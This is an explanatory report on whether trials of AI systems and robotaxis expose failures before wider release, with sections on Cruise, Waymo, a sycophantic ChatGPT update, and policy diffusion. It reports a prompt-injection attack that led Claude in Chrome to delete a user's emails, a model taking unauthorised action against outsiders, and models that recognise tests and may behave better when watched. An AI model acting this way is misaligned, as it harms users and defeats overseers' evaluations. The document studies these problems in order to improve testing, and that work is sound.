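| AI Airlock, second phase | 51 applied, 7 chosen | The companies | Only TORTUS, in a shadow run | Invented statements in notes, monitoring that missed a disease | The MHRA recommended new guidance |
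| FCA AI Live Testing | 8 firms in the second round | The firms, with specialist support | Yes | Evaluation due in early 2027 | Too early to judge |
| Singapore assurance pilot | 17 organisations, 16 testers | Outside specialists | Real products, mostly test inputs | Leak of confidential information in Mandarin | Advice on testing |
| Norwegian data-protection sandbox | A few projects in each round | Participants, with the regulator | NTNU used Copilot in a real workplace | Careless file permissions that Copilot exposes | Advice to organisations |
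| UK data-protection sandbox | Selected projects, including Onfido's | Participants, with the regulator | Varied | Difficulty of measuring bias without data on ethnicity | Advice to participants |
| Spanish AI Act pilot | 12 systems chosen | The companies, with expert help | Mainly a compliance exercise | Mostly questions about compliance | 16 guides |
| Utah prescription trial | 1 company | The company, with doctors' checks | Yes | Manipulation of the public chatbot, found by outsiders | The state relaxed its rules for the trial |

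## Do company trials of AI reveal failures before expansion?

Company trials have revealed failures early when testers tried to cause them, as Anthropic's did before the company widened access to its browser agent. They have revealed less when the company tracked a measure that the failure barely affected. Cruise's robotaxis rarely needed a human to take over, and Waymo's crash less often than human drivers do, yet both companies expanded with serious faults. Early users liked a ChatGPT update, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people. More recently, some AI models have been able to recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

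### California's permits and the takeover count

California approves robotaxis in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing with nobody at the wheel, and a third for deployment, which means general use outside a test. To carry passengers, a company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which has its own pilot and deployment stages and allows fares only in deployment. At each stage, officials rely heavily on what the company certifies and reports about its own cars.

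The best-known figure in those reports is the number of disengagements, which are times when the safety driver takes over or the software gives up control because of a fault or danger. In the reports for 2022, General Motors' Cruise had about one disengagement every 96,000 miles, and Alphabet's Waymo had about one every 17,000. By this measure Cruise performed more than five times as well as Waymo, but it lost its driverless permits within a year.

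A company can lower its count of disengagements, the times a safety driver takes over from the car, by testing on easy roads. It can also tell drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes the test more dangerous. The company judges which takeovers were necessary for safety and has to report only those. Each one counts equally, whether it prevented a death or a scratch. Once the company moves from testing to deployment, it no longer has to report disengagements, even though many more people are then exposed to its cars.

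### The Cruise collision

In August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire chief had already complained that driverless cars had gotten in the way of emergency crews about 55 times that year. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet.

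On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The car's software misclassified the crash as a minor side impact, and the car was designed to pull over after such impacts. It pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her. Pulling over was meant as a safeguard, as were the automatic stops that probably blocked the roads in Wuhan.

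Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change the software. In the recall notice, it estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by then. At that rate, a trial of that length had a 5% to 39% chance of including such a collision, so more cautious expansion might have missed the fault too. Cruise could have tested for it by placing a dummy under a car on a closed track.

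The day after the collision, Cruise staff met the DMV and other regulators and played them a video, but did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings, and that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The DMV said it saw only the footage up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

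The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but found no proof of a plan to deceive them. Cruise still paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. California's staged permits could work only if the DMV learned what happened at each stage, but it depended on Cruise to explain the worst accident, and Cruise had a lot to lose by doing so.

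### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for such a bus, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. By then, Waymo had been carrying the public without a driver for about five years, first in Phoenix and later in other cities.

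The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check footage from its own buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reported that the district found Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 20 times since the first week of classes in August. In one case a pupil was still crossing the street. Waymo's sensors had presumably recorded the same events, but the public learned of them through a bystander's video and the district's cameras.

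Waymo's first assurances were premature. It wrote to the district about software updates on 5 November 2025, but five of the violations the district documented came after that letter. Waymo updated the software again on 17 November and said its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road during school pick-up and drop-off. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

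One of the later violations had a different cause from the earlier ones. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, the car then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Ekbatani reports that Waymo had tested its software on the district's buses in December, but a software test would not reveal how a remote worker behaves during normal service.

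Waymo's comparison with human drivers may well be right, since five human drivers passed the same bus. But unlike an individual driver's mistake, a fault in Waymo's software or its remote assistance can recur in thousands of cars.

In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a query into whether Waymo's fix had worked in 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding, that the total number of incidents is not public, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

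Without that total, outsiders cannot tell whether the fix helped. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the three months before it and 30 in the nine months after. The monthly rate would have halved even though most of the incidents came after the fix, and the rate per mile would have fallen further if the fleet had grown. NHTSA has the figures to make this comparison. The Austin district could also have used its bus cameras to measure the rate of illegal passes before and after each update, if Waymo had agreed to wait for the results.

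### What the crash rates cover

Over the same period Waymo published a very good crash record. In September 2026 it said that over 271 million miles its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers.

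To estimate the human figure, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and traffic volumes on similar kinds of road in the places where it operates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, calls the results promising but warns that they depend on the method. If the allowance assumes that a third of human injury crashes go unreported, removing it would lower the reduction from 82% to about 73%, which would still be a large improvement over human drivers.

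An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). However, Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception, so a company's average across cities may be a poor guide to its safety in the next one.

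Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. The rate is the better measure of how well the cars drive, but a hospital or fire service planning for the consequences would need the count.

Waymo said that none of the incidents behind its school-bus recall had caused an injury, so it can have a low crash rate and still have a serious problem with school buses. If one in 1,000 illegal passes hit a child, there would be only about a 2% chance of such a collision in 24 passes. The crash rate would therefore probably not reveal the problem until a child was hurt. Counting illegal passes reveals it much sooner, for the same reason that near misses help to forecast a language model's rare failures.

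### A ChatGPT update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the update before release. Automated tests covered maths, coding and conversation, and the safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version.

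OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company went with the users' ratings despite the testers' unease.

By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the update was a mistake. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The response was quick, but ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time, and some were asking it for deeply personal advice.

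Adding more users to the A/B test would have made the result more precise but would not have changed it, because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This training was designed to produce good ratings, so good ratings were weak evidence that the answers were good for people. The company's early view was that several changes had together weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check, although each had looked beneficial when tested separately.

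OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to its expert testers, and it promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the ratings are good. That policy will sometimes delay sound updates. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers are uneasy about 60% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. Of 100 updates, they would flag 6 flawed and 18 sound ones, so three out of four warnings would be false alarms. Catching six flawed updates would still be well worth a few extra days of testing for each warning.

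OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and, in some cases, to run an early trial with users who volunteer to give feedback. Volunteers are unlikely to be typical users, and people who enjoy trying unfinished software may be less vulnerable to flattery than someone who asks ChatGPT for advice in a crisis. Their feedback could still be useful if OpenAI uses it to find faults and doesn't use their average rating to predict everyone else's.

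### Attacking a browser agent before wider release

Anthropic's trial of a browser agent worked better because the company measured attacks instead of user satisfaction. The agent is a Chrome extension that lets the company's Claude models click, type and fill in forms for a user. It is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them. In one test, Claude followed instructions in an email posing as a message from an employer's security team and deleted the user's emails without asking.

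The trial began in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reported that, across 123 test cases, 23.6% of attacks succeeded before the company added new defences and 11.2% afterwards. In a smaller set of attacks that exploit browser features, such as hidden form fields, the success rate fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic asked for testers whose work was not safety-critical, blocked financial sites, and advised against using the agent for legal or medical matters.

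These figures came from Anthropic's own test attacks, not from the 1,000 users. That was sensible, since criminals have little reason to target so few people. The company ran the tests in a mode where Claude acts without asking permission, so the results did not depend on a user noticing and stopping an attack. Anthropic published the 11.2% figure, which allowed outsiders to judge it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called it "a catastrophic failure rate".

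Anthropic opened the extension to all subscribers on its most expensive individual plan in November 2025, and to all paying customers in December. In 2026, it made the agent generally available and, by default, let a second AI system approve many actions that users previously had to confirm. The table shows how often attacks succeeded at three of these stages.

| Stage and test | Model | Before added safeguards | With them |
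|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 test cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, automated attacker that adapts | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| General release, stronger attacks by professionals | Opus 4.5 with November 2025 safeguards | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| General release, same attacks | Opus 5 with current safeguards | 3.8% | 0% |

The third row is the most informative. In November the safeguards appeared to stop more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.5, but against the stronger attacks they stopped about one in 20. The two rates are not directly comparable because the tests differ in other ways, including how long the model could reason and how Anthropic graded the results. Even so, the 1.4% figure covers one set of attacks, and a determined human attacker in November could probably have done much better.

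When Anthropic published the November figures, it warned that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk and that the problem was far from solved. Its later post, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, explains that the company replaced its original test with the harder one after no attack succeeded against its newest models. A company that only wanted to look safe could have kept using the old test and reporting a success rate of zero.

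On the harder test, 0.3% of attacks against one recent model, Fable 5, succeeded even with every safeguard on. Anthropic says these attacks would have done little damage. But at that rate about 3,000 in a million attacks would succeed, and attackers will keep inventing new ones. The posts do not include how many attacks the pilot's users encountered or whether any succeeded, so the trial's value is clearest for the faults Anthropic's own testers found.

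### Models that recognise a test

All these trials rely on the system behaving the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. Recent evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, casts doubt on this. During one of the institute's security tests in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people unconnected with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated by running eight recent models through simulated tasks in which the models could take similar action.

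Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked outsiders much less often, but they also suspected much more often that the task was a test of their conduct. The researchers could not determine whether the improvement came from better training, the models' recognising the test, or both. Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

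A small calculation shows why this matters. Let a be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, and suppose it misbehaves with probability m when it does not suspect one and never when it does. The misbehaviour rate in the test is then

(1 − a) × m

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 10% of runs, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 18% of runs. If the next model differs only in suspecting a test in 95% of runs, they will see misbehaviour in 1%. The new model would appear 18 times as safe, but it would misbehave about as often as before in real use, where it seldom suspected a test.

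Awareness can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may take risks it would avoid if it thought real people could be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's suspicion that its surroundings are simulated from its suspicion that someone is assessing its conduct. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of a fault, partly because some models believe they are in a simulation even during real use. Mythos 5 had also described its real targets as simulated, often on very poor grounds.

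Knowing how often a model recognises a test is not enough to correct for the effect on its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema argues that Anthropic hardly estimated whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

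Chinese officials who spend more on a policy during its pilot create a similar problem, because the results the ministry sees depend partly on its own attention. The officials' extra effort was easier to detect, however, because it cost money that Wang and Yang could find in county budgets. A model can change its behaviour without extra spending, and its written reasoning may not mention the test that prompted the change. Training that rewards good conduct in recognisable tests could produce the same pattern even if the model has nothing like an official's ambition.

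The distortion is also harder to reduce in AI tests. A ministry can send inspectors unannounced or leave a site alone for a year, but an AI evaluator has to make the test hard to distinguish from ordinary work, for example by replaying real conversations as OpenAI's researchers did. A more capable model may detect smaller differences. Until evaluators can do this reliably, misbehaviour in a test will be much stronger evidence than good behaviour.

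## Do lessons from trials reach the rules for wider use?

Findings from trials sometimes reach the rules for wider use, but most of the evidence is about successes that others copied. It is much harder to tell whether a warning from one trial stopped anyone from repeating the mistake. Findings can be passed on in at least five ways, each with its own obstacles.

| Route | Example | What can block it |
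|---|---|---|
| A changed product | AutoMedica reduced the number of questions its medical assistant failed to answer | Confidentiality, so competitors with the same fault hear nothing |
| Published guidance | Norwegian advice to fix file permissions before switching on Copilot | Nobody is responsible for writing it, or nobody has to follow it |
| An amended law | South Korea's legalisation of shared kitchens | The ministry in charge of the law did not run the trial |
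| A model for other places | China's demonstration zones | Rival officials don't want to copy each other |
| Staff who move | Chinese officials who take their ideas to the next city | The city they leave may lose interest |

The quickest way to apply a lesson is to change the product, because the company that finds a fault can often fix it itself. But the fix protects only that company's customers. Baidu may have corrected whatever stopped its taxis in Wuhan, but other robotaxi companies can't check for a cause that nobody has disclosed. The exit reports that EU law requires could spread some findings more widely, depending on who gets to read them.

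### How ideas spread between Chinese cities

In the largest study of how policies spread, Luo and colleagues searched 3.7 million Chinese policy documents and local government work reports from 2004 to 2020, identified 115,679 policy keywords, and recorded which government body used each one first. About 80% of new ideas began locally. Of these, about two-thirds spread to several other prefectures within three years, and nearly a quarter eventually became national pilots or directives.

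That is well below the 54% of completed trials that led to national policies in Wang and Yang's data, even though Luo and colleagues also count ideas that reached only a national pilot. The trials in Wang and Yang's study had already attracted a ministry's interest, which most local ideas never do.

In China, how early a city adopts important policies depends more on who governs it than on which city it is. The researchers could separate the two influences because China regularly moves officials between cities. If cities adopt policies early whenever a particular official runs them, the official is probably the reason, whereas if one city is always early, whoever is in charge, the reason is the city. Differences between officials explained five times as much of the variation in early adoption as differences between cities. Officials evidently take a habit of early adoption with them, though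 this doesn't show that they also take along what they learned from a policy's failures.

When the politician who created a policy leaves, adoption of the policy immediately falls by about 40%. Luo and colleagues conclude that officials promote their own inventions to earn political credit. A good policy may therefore stop spreading because nobody is left to argue for it, though the fall is welcome if a bad policy had spread only because its inventor was persuasive. Officials have even less reason to spread warnings, since telling other cities about their own mistakes rarely helps their careers.

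Rivalry is another obstacle, because cities are less likely to learn from each other when their leaders are similar in age, education and experience, and so probably competing for the same promotions. The researchers' example is the rationing of car licence plates, which Shanghai auctions and Beijing allocates by lottery. A city might still study a rival's failures closely, because its leaders would get no less credit for avoiding them. The keywords can't show whether this happens.

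### Orders from the centre

Orders from Beijing can spread a policy despite rivalry, because cities follow them regardless of who had the idea. After 2013, the share of local governments' policies that were top-down rose by about 30%, and the average central directive reached nearly three times as many prefectures. Local governments also became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word.

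Officials' incentives had changed. Before 2013, an official whose record of innovation was one standard deviation better had about 8% better promotion prospects. That advantage then disappeared, and officials who complied quickly and thoroughly with central orders gained a similar one instead.

The drawback was that many places got policies that didn't suit them. Luo and colleagues found that top-down industrial policies were 18% to 22% less well matched to local industry and private investment. Some provinces with little wind, for instance, built uneconomic wind farms. Policies worked better in industries that already suited the place. The researchers compared industries within the same city and year, so a local recession or a new mayor could not explain this result. They estimate that the mismatch led to ¥400 billion in lost output and ¥32 billion in lost exports, along with about 750 fewer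 patents a year. By their calculation, the costs of centralisation were more than four times its benefits.

These figures cover industrial policy, where adapting policy to local conditions is especially important. For a safety rule, word-for-word copying may be what a country needs. If one city discovers that a robotaxi can drag a pedestrian, a national order to fix the software should reach every city and leave little room for local variation. But the central government has to hear about the fault first, and officials who are promoted for compliance have less reason to run the trials that would reveal it.

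### American cities and their own results

A city can fail to act on a finding even when it ran the trial itself. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a national nudge unit. The trials tested changes to communications such as letters and emails. The cities later used the tested version after only 27% of the trials.

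The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which tested messages cities adopted. The best predictor was whether the trial had changed a message the city already sent. Cities adopted 67% of changes to existing messages but 12% of new messages.

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos mainly blame organisational inertia. Suppose a finance department sends a tax reminder every January. If a trial improves the wording, staff only have to update the template. If the trial shows that a second reminder in March would help, someone has to find the budget and remember to send it after the trial team has gone, so the second reminder may be dropped even if nobody opposes it.

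The same problem applies to safeguards. An automatic check built into a hospital's software will probably remain after a pilot ends, but a weekly review of the software's mistakes will continue only if someone runs it. If the strength of the evidence has little influence on adoption, a disappointing result may also do little to remove a practice that is already routine. Cities might react more strongly to evidence of injuries than to a weak response to a letter, but these trials can't show whether they would.

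### Getting evidence to people who can use it

Sometimes the obstacle is that leaders haven't seen the evidence. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested this in experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, described in *How Research Affects Policy*. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay for the results of evaluation studies and changed their beliefs after reading them. In another, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

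That is a large effect for a single piece of information, but tax reminders are easy to adopt because they are cheap, bring in money and need little cooperation from anyone else. A mayor who learned that a popular AI service was unsafe would have to spend money or withdraw it.

The mayors also valued larger studies more, but on average they did not distinguish between research from rich and poor countries. A mayor could therefore be very confident in a large trial from places unlike their own.

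Training may help officials judge evidence from trials. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen randomly assigned some of Pakistan's deputy ministers to training in causal inference, the methods for working out whether a policy caused a result. The trained officials were willing to pay more for evidence from randomised trials and less for correlations. They were also about twice as likely to choose a policy that a randomised trial supported.

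Officials with this training would be better able to ask whether a pilot succeeded because of the policy or because the city that hosted it was rich. But if they applied the training to every question, their distrust of anecdotes might lead them to dismiss a report of one passenger trapped in a driverless car. That report would be almost no evidence of the average effect of robotaxis, but it could be the trial's most useful result for anyone looking for failure modes.

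### What happened to the AI Airlock's findings

The UK's AI Airlock has published enough for outsiders to trace how its findings inform policy. Woodnewton evaluated the second phase using interviews, observation and surveys. According to the MHRA, participants were consistently satisfied with how the programme ran and said it had clarified their own cases. Their most consistent concern was that the whole sector needed clearer guidance and policy change.

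The second-phase report made 31 recommendations. Thirteen are for the MHRA, ten for manufacturers and seven for approved bodies, the organisations that check riskier devices before they go on sale. The remaining one is for "all stakeholders" to consider how to ensure accountability for healthcare products that don't count as medical devices, so no particular organisation is responsible for acting on it. None of the 31 has a deadline, and according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, the programme's reports are not formal guidance.

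The findings did reach the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA launched in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The Commission's research report has a section on the Airlock that covers hallucinations, the need to monitor products after release, and the risk of circularity when one AI system evaluates another. The Commission (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September, and the UK government's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepted all 44 less than four weeks later.

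The table follows four of the Airlock's concerns. The middle column draws on HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, and the last column on the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

| Concern in the Airlock | What the Commission recommended | What the government promised |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear rules for updating an AI product | A way to authorise planned changes in advance | Draft guidance by December 2026 |
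| Tests before release that don't reproduce real use | Staged authorisation while evidence accumulates | To explore new staged pathways |
| Unclear boundary between medical devices and other software | A clearer definition and a better classification system | A consultation starting in 2027 |
| Weak accountability for products outside device regulation | Distinct responsibilities for manufacturers, healthcare providers and others | A roadmap for all 44 recommendations by spring 2027 |

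The overlap is considerable, but the Commission might have made much the same recommendations without the Airlock. It also held public discussions and industry meetings and issued a call for evidence. In that research, 73% of respondents disagreed that the existing rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance.

The proposal to authorise changes in advance is a good example. A manufacturer would submit a plan for how it expects to modify its product and control the risks. The MHRA and its American and Canadian counterparts published principles for such plans in October 2023, before the Airlock opened. The MHRA then explored the plans with several companies in the Airlock, and one of its officials presented the idea to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in March (*Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission*, 2026). The sandbox probably helped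 the regulator work out the details of a policy it already favoured.

Some findings were also stated with more certainty as they were passed on. The Commission's research report says the Airlock highlighted the importance of professional experience and working conditions "in shaping safety outcomes". That statement probably rests on the Newton's Tree study of eight X-ray readers. If so, a tentative result reached the people writing policy without its caveats.

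### A known fault that the rules did not cover

TORTUS's AI scribe is a harder test because it had a measured failure. About a fifth of its draft notes drifted even with both safeguards on, a result that was public by June 2026. HTN reports that the MHRA has since clarified that some voice tools are not regulated as medical devices if they are meant only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. It advises users of these tools to consider carefully what they need to deploy them safely.

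Unintended errors don't change a product's legal class, so the regulator may not have overlooked the finding. But hospitals using unregulated scribes now have to arrange their own checks, which depend partly on busy doctors, whose attention the Airlock's experts worried about.

The Commission warned of a related weakness. Many manufacturers put their own products in the lowest-risk class, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks, and some of these products may need more oversight before use. The planned consultation on classification could lead to a change. Until then, the finding is published in a long case study, but almost nobody is required to act on it.

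The MHRA opened applications for a third phase of the Airlock on the day the government accepted the recommendations. This phase will focus on monitoring products after release, which is reasonable given that NHS England's monitoring missed an invented disease. The sandbox's findings have therefore led to recommendations, which have led to another round of the sandbox. Three years of funding should give participants longer to test, but the MHRA will also need staff whose job is to turn the results into rules.

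### South Korea's count of changed laws

South Korea set up its sandboxes so that trials could lead to changes in the law. They opened in 2019, and by early 2022 the government counted about 630 approved projects. It had changed laws or other rules for roughly 130 of them, about one in five.

One in five is hard to interpret as a success rate because recent projects had barely started and could not be expected to have changed a law yet. Several companies may also test the same service, in which case one amendment resolves the legal question for all of them. A better measure would be the number of distinct legal questions from one year's approved projects that the government had answered five years later.

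South Korea's shared kitchens are an example of the process working well. Food law required each business to have its own kitchen. In 2019 a sandbox project let two businesses use the same kitchen at a motorway service area, one during the day and the other at night. The government later amended the law to allow shared kitchens generally.

Such changes are slow partly because the ministry that runs a sandbox often doesn't control the rule that needs to change. South Korea tried to solve this in 2021 by letting participating companies ask for a change in the law. The responsible ministry must consider the request, and if it agrees, the company can get a temporary permit while the law is being amended. This makes a ministry responsible for each finding and keeps companies from having to close while they wait for parliament.

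But the owner is a company that wants permission to operate. If a trial revealed a danger and the ministry decided to keep its ban, the project would count as one that had not changed the law, even though it might have taught the ministry more than any other. The OECD observes that South Korea finds it difficult to turn results into better regulation, but in some of those cases, leaving the law alone may have been right.

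### Copying successes and heeding warnings

All the large studies here, from China, the United States and Brazil, measure whether governments adopted something, such as a new keyword, a reworded letter or an amended law. They provide good evidence about whether governments copy policies that succeeded elsewhere, but very little about whether they avoid policies that failed. A city that decides against a policy because it failed in a neighbouring city has the same records as a city that never heard of the policy.

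Hearing only about successes can make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose ten cities try an AI system for assessing benefit claims, and it works well in seven but wrongly cuts off payments in three. If officials publicise only their successes, an eleventh city will hear of seven good results. It would be better informed if it heard only from the three cities where the system failed, and they explained what went wrong.

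Most of the warnings that clearly reached national policy were already public, such as the complaints about social credit penalties and the stranded taxis in Wuhan. Public failures put pressure on officials who might otherwise have kept quiet. The public doesn't see a chatbot leak confidential information in one language or an AI scribe invent a patient's history, so it learns of such failures only if someone chooses to publish the findings.

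Researchers could measure the spread of warnings by adapting the Brazilian experiment. They could send a short account of the errors TORTUS found to a random half of a set of hospitals that use AI scribes and, six months later, count how many hospitals in each half check a sample of notes against what patients and doctors said.

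## Which designs expose failure, and do AI sandbox laws require them?

A trial can reveal more about safety without becoming larger or longer. TORTUS learned how often its AI scribe invented statements because it ran the scribe on real consultations, and a school district in Austin could count Waymo's illegal passes because it had its own cameras. Other trials could copy both methods. The table lists eight design features of this kind and the error each one corrects.

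| Design feature | Error it corrects |
|---|---|
| Random choice of sites within groups | Testing only where success is likely |
| Some deliberately hard sites | Missing failures that need difficult conditions |
| Failure criteria fixed in advance | Explaining away a bad result afterwards |
| Independent measurement | Lenient marking by people who gain from success |
| Shadow run | Relying on artificial cases, or harming people to get real ones |
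| Exposure limits and a stopping rule | Letting harm continue while officials decide what to do |
| Published negative results | Letting other places repeat a known mistake |
| Monitoring after the trial | Missing failures that are slow, rare or caused by scale |

Random choice works best within groups of similar sites, a method called stratified sampling. Suppose 12 of a country's 120 hospitals are in remote areas. A simple lottery for 12 trial places has about a 26% chance of choosing no remote hospitals. Separate lotteries for city, town and remote hospitals remove that risk.

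Evaluators should report the hard sites separately. If a tool fails in 1% of cases at 12 randomly chosen hospitals and in 6% at four hard ones, the average of all 16 is 2.25%, more than double the 1% from the random sites, which is the best estimate of the national rate. The 6% is still useful because it shows which hospitals need extra safeguards before they get the tool.

Medical research offers some evidence for fixing the criteria in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers were registering their main outcome beforehand, only two did. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole fall. But a researcher who measures ten outcomes and picks one afterwards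 is more likely to find a benefit by chance than one who picks it beforehand.

An evaluator's independence depends partly on who controls the data. An outside evaluator who sees only the cases a developer selects can't find much, and one who needs the developer's consent to publish may have to withhold findings. Where possible, graders should also not know whether an answer came from the AI or a human.

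### What drug trials can teach

Drug companies already use most of these features. In phase 1, a company typically gives a new drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, it treats up to several hundred patients and looks for benefits and side effects. In phase 3, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients, and in phase 4, it follows people who take the drug after approval.

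The number of people at risk therefore grows only as evidence accumulates. In large trials, an independent committee often looks at the results early and can recommend stopping the trial. American law also requires companies to register most trials and post the results, including disappointing ones, though many post them late.

The comparison with drug trials fails in four ways. One is that a drug stays the same from year to year, but if a company updates its software every month, the version that passes a year of trials will be 12 updates old. Regulators could require companies to quickly rerun stored cases after a small update and do a new shadow run after a large one.

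An AI tool's effect depends heavily on the hospital's staff, records and other software, whereas a drug's effect depends mainly on the patient's body. If an AI trial enrols three thousand patients at one hospital, which would be large for a drug trial, its effective sample size is therefore closer to one.

Drug trials usually assume that treating one patient doesn't affect the others. That assumption fails for a tool that ranks patients, because moving one patient up the queue makes another wait longer.

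The last difference makes AI easier to test safely. A hospital can test software in a shadow run, where it processes real cases without affecting care, but nobody can give a patient a drug and prevent it from acting. An AI developer can therefore get evidence from thousands of real cases before putting any patient at risk.

Even drug trials miss failures. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Drugs that pass phase 3 still need phase 4 studies after approval, and an AI tool that passes its trial will still need monitoring.

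### A trial plan for ranking emergency patients

Suppose a health ministry wants to introduce an AI tool that ranks patients in emergency departments by how urgently they need a doctor, a job that nurses do now. The country has 120 departments, of which 48 are in cities, 60 in towns and 12 in remote areas. Each sees about 100 patients a day, and 2% of these patients are critical. (All the figures are invented.)

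The most important failure is a miss, which the plan defines as putting a critical patient in one of the two least urgent of five categories. Patients count as critical if they die, enter intensive care or need emergency surgery within 24 hours. Hospitals record these events anyway, so nobody's opinion of the tool can influence the count. But if a nurse spots a sick patient and quick treatment keeps him out of intensive care, he won't count as critical, even if the tool would have made him wait. Independent doctors therefore also review a random sample of 500 other patients.

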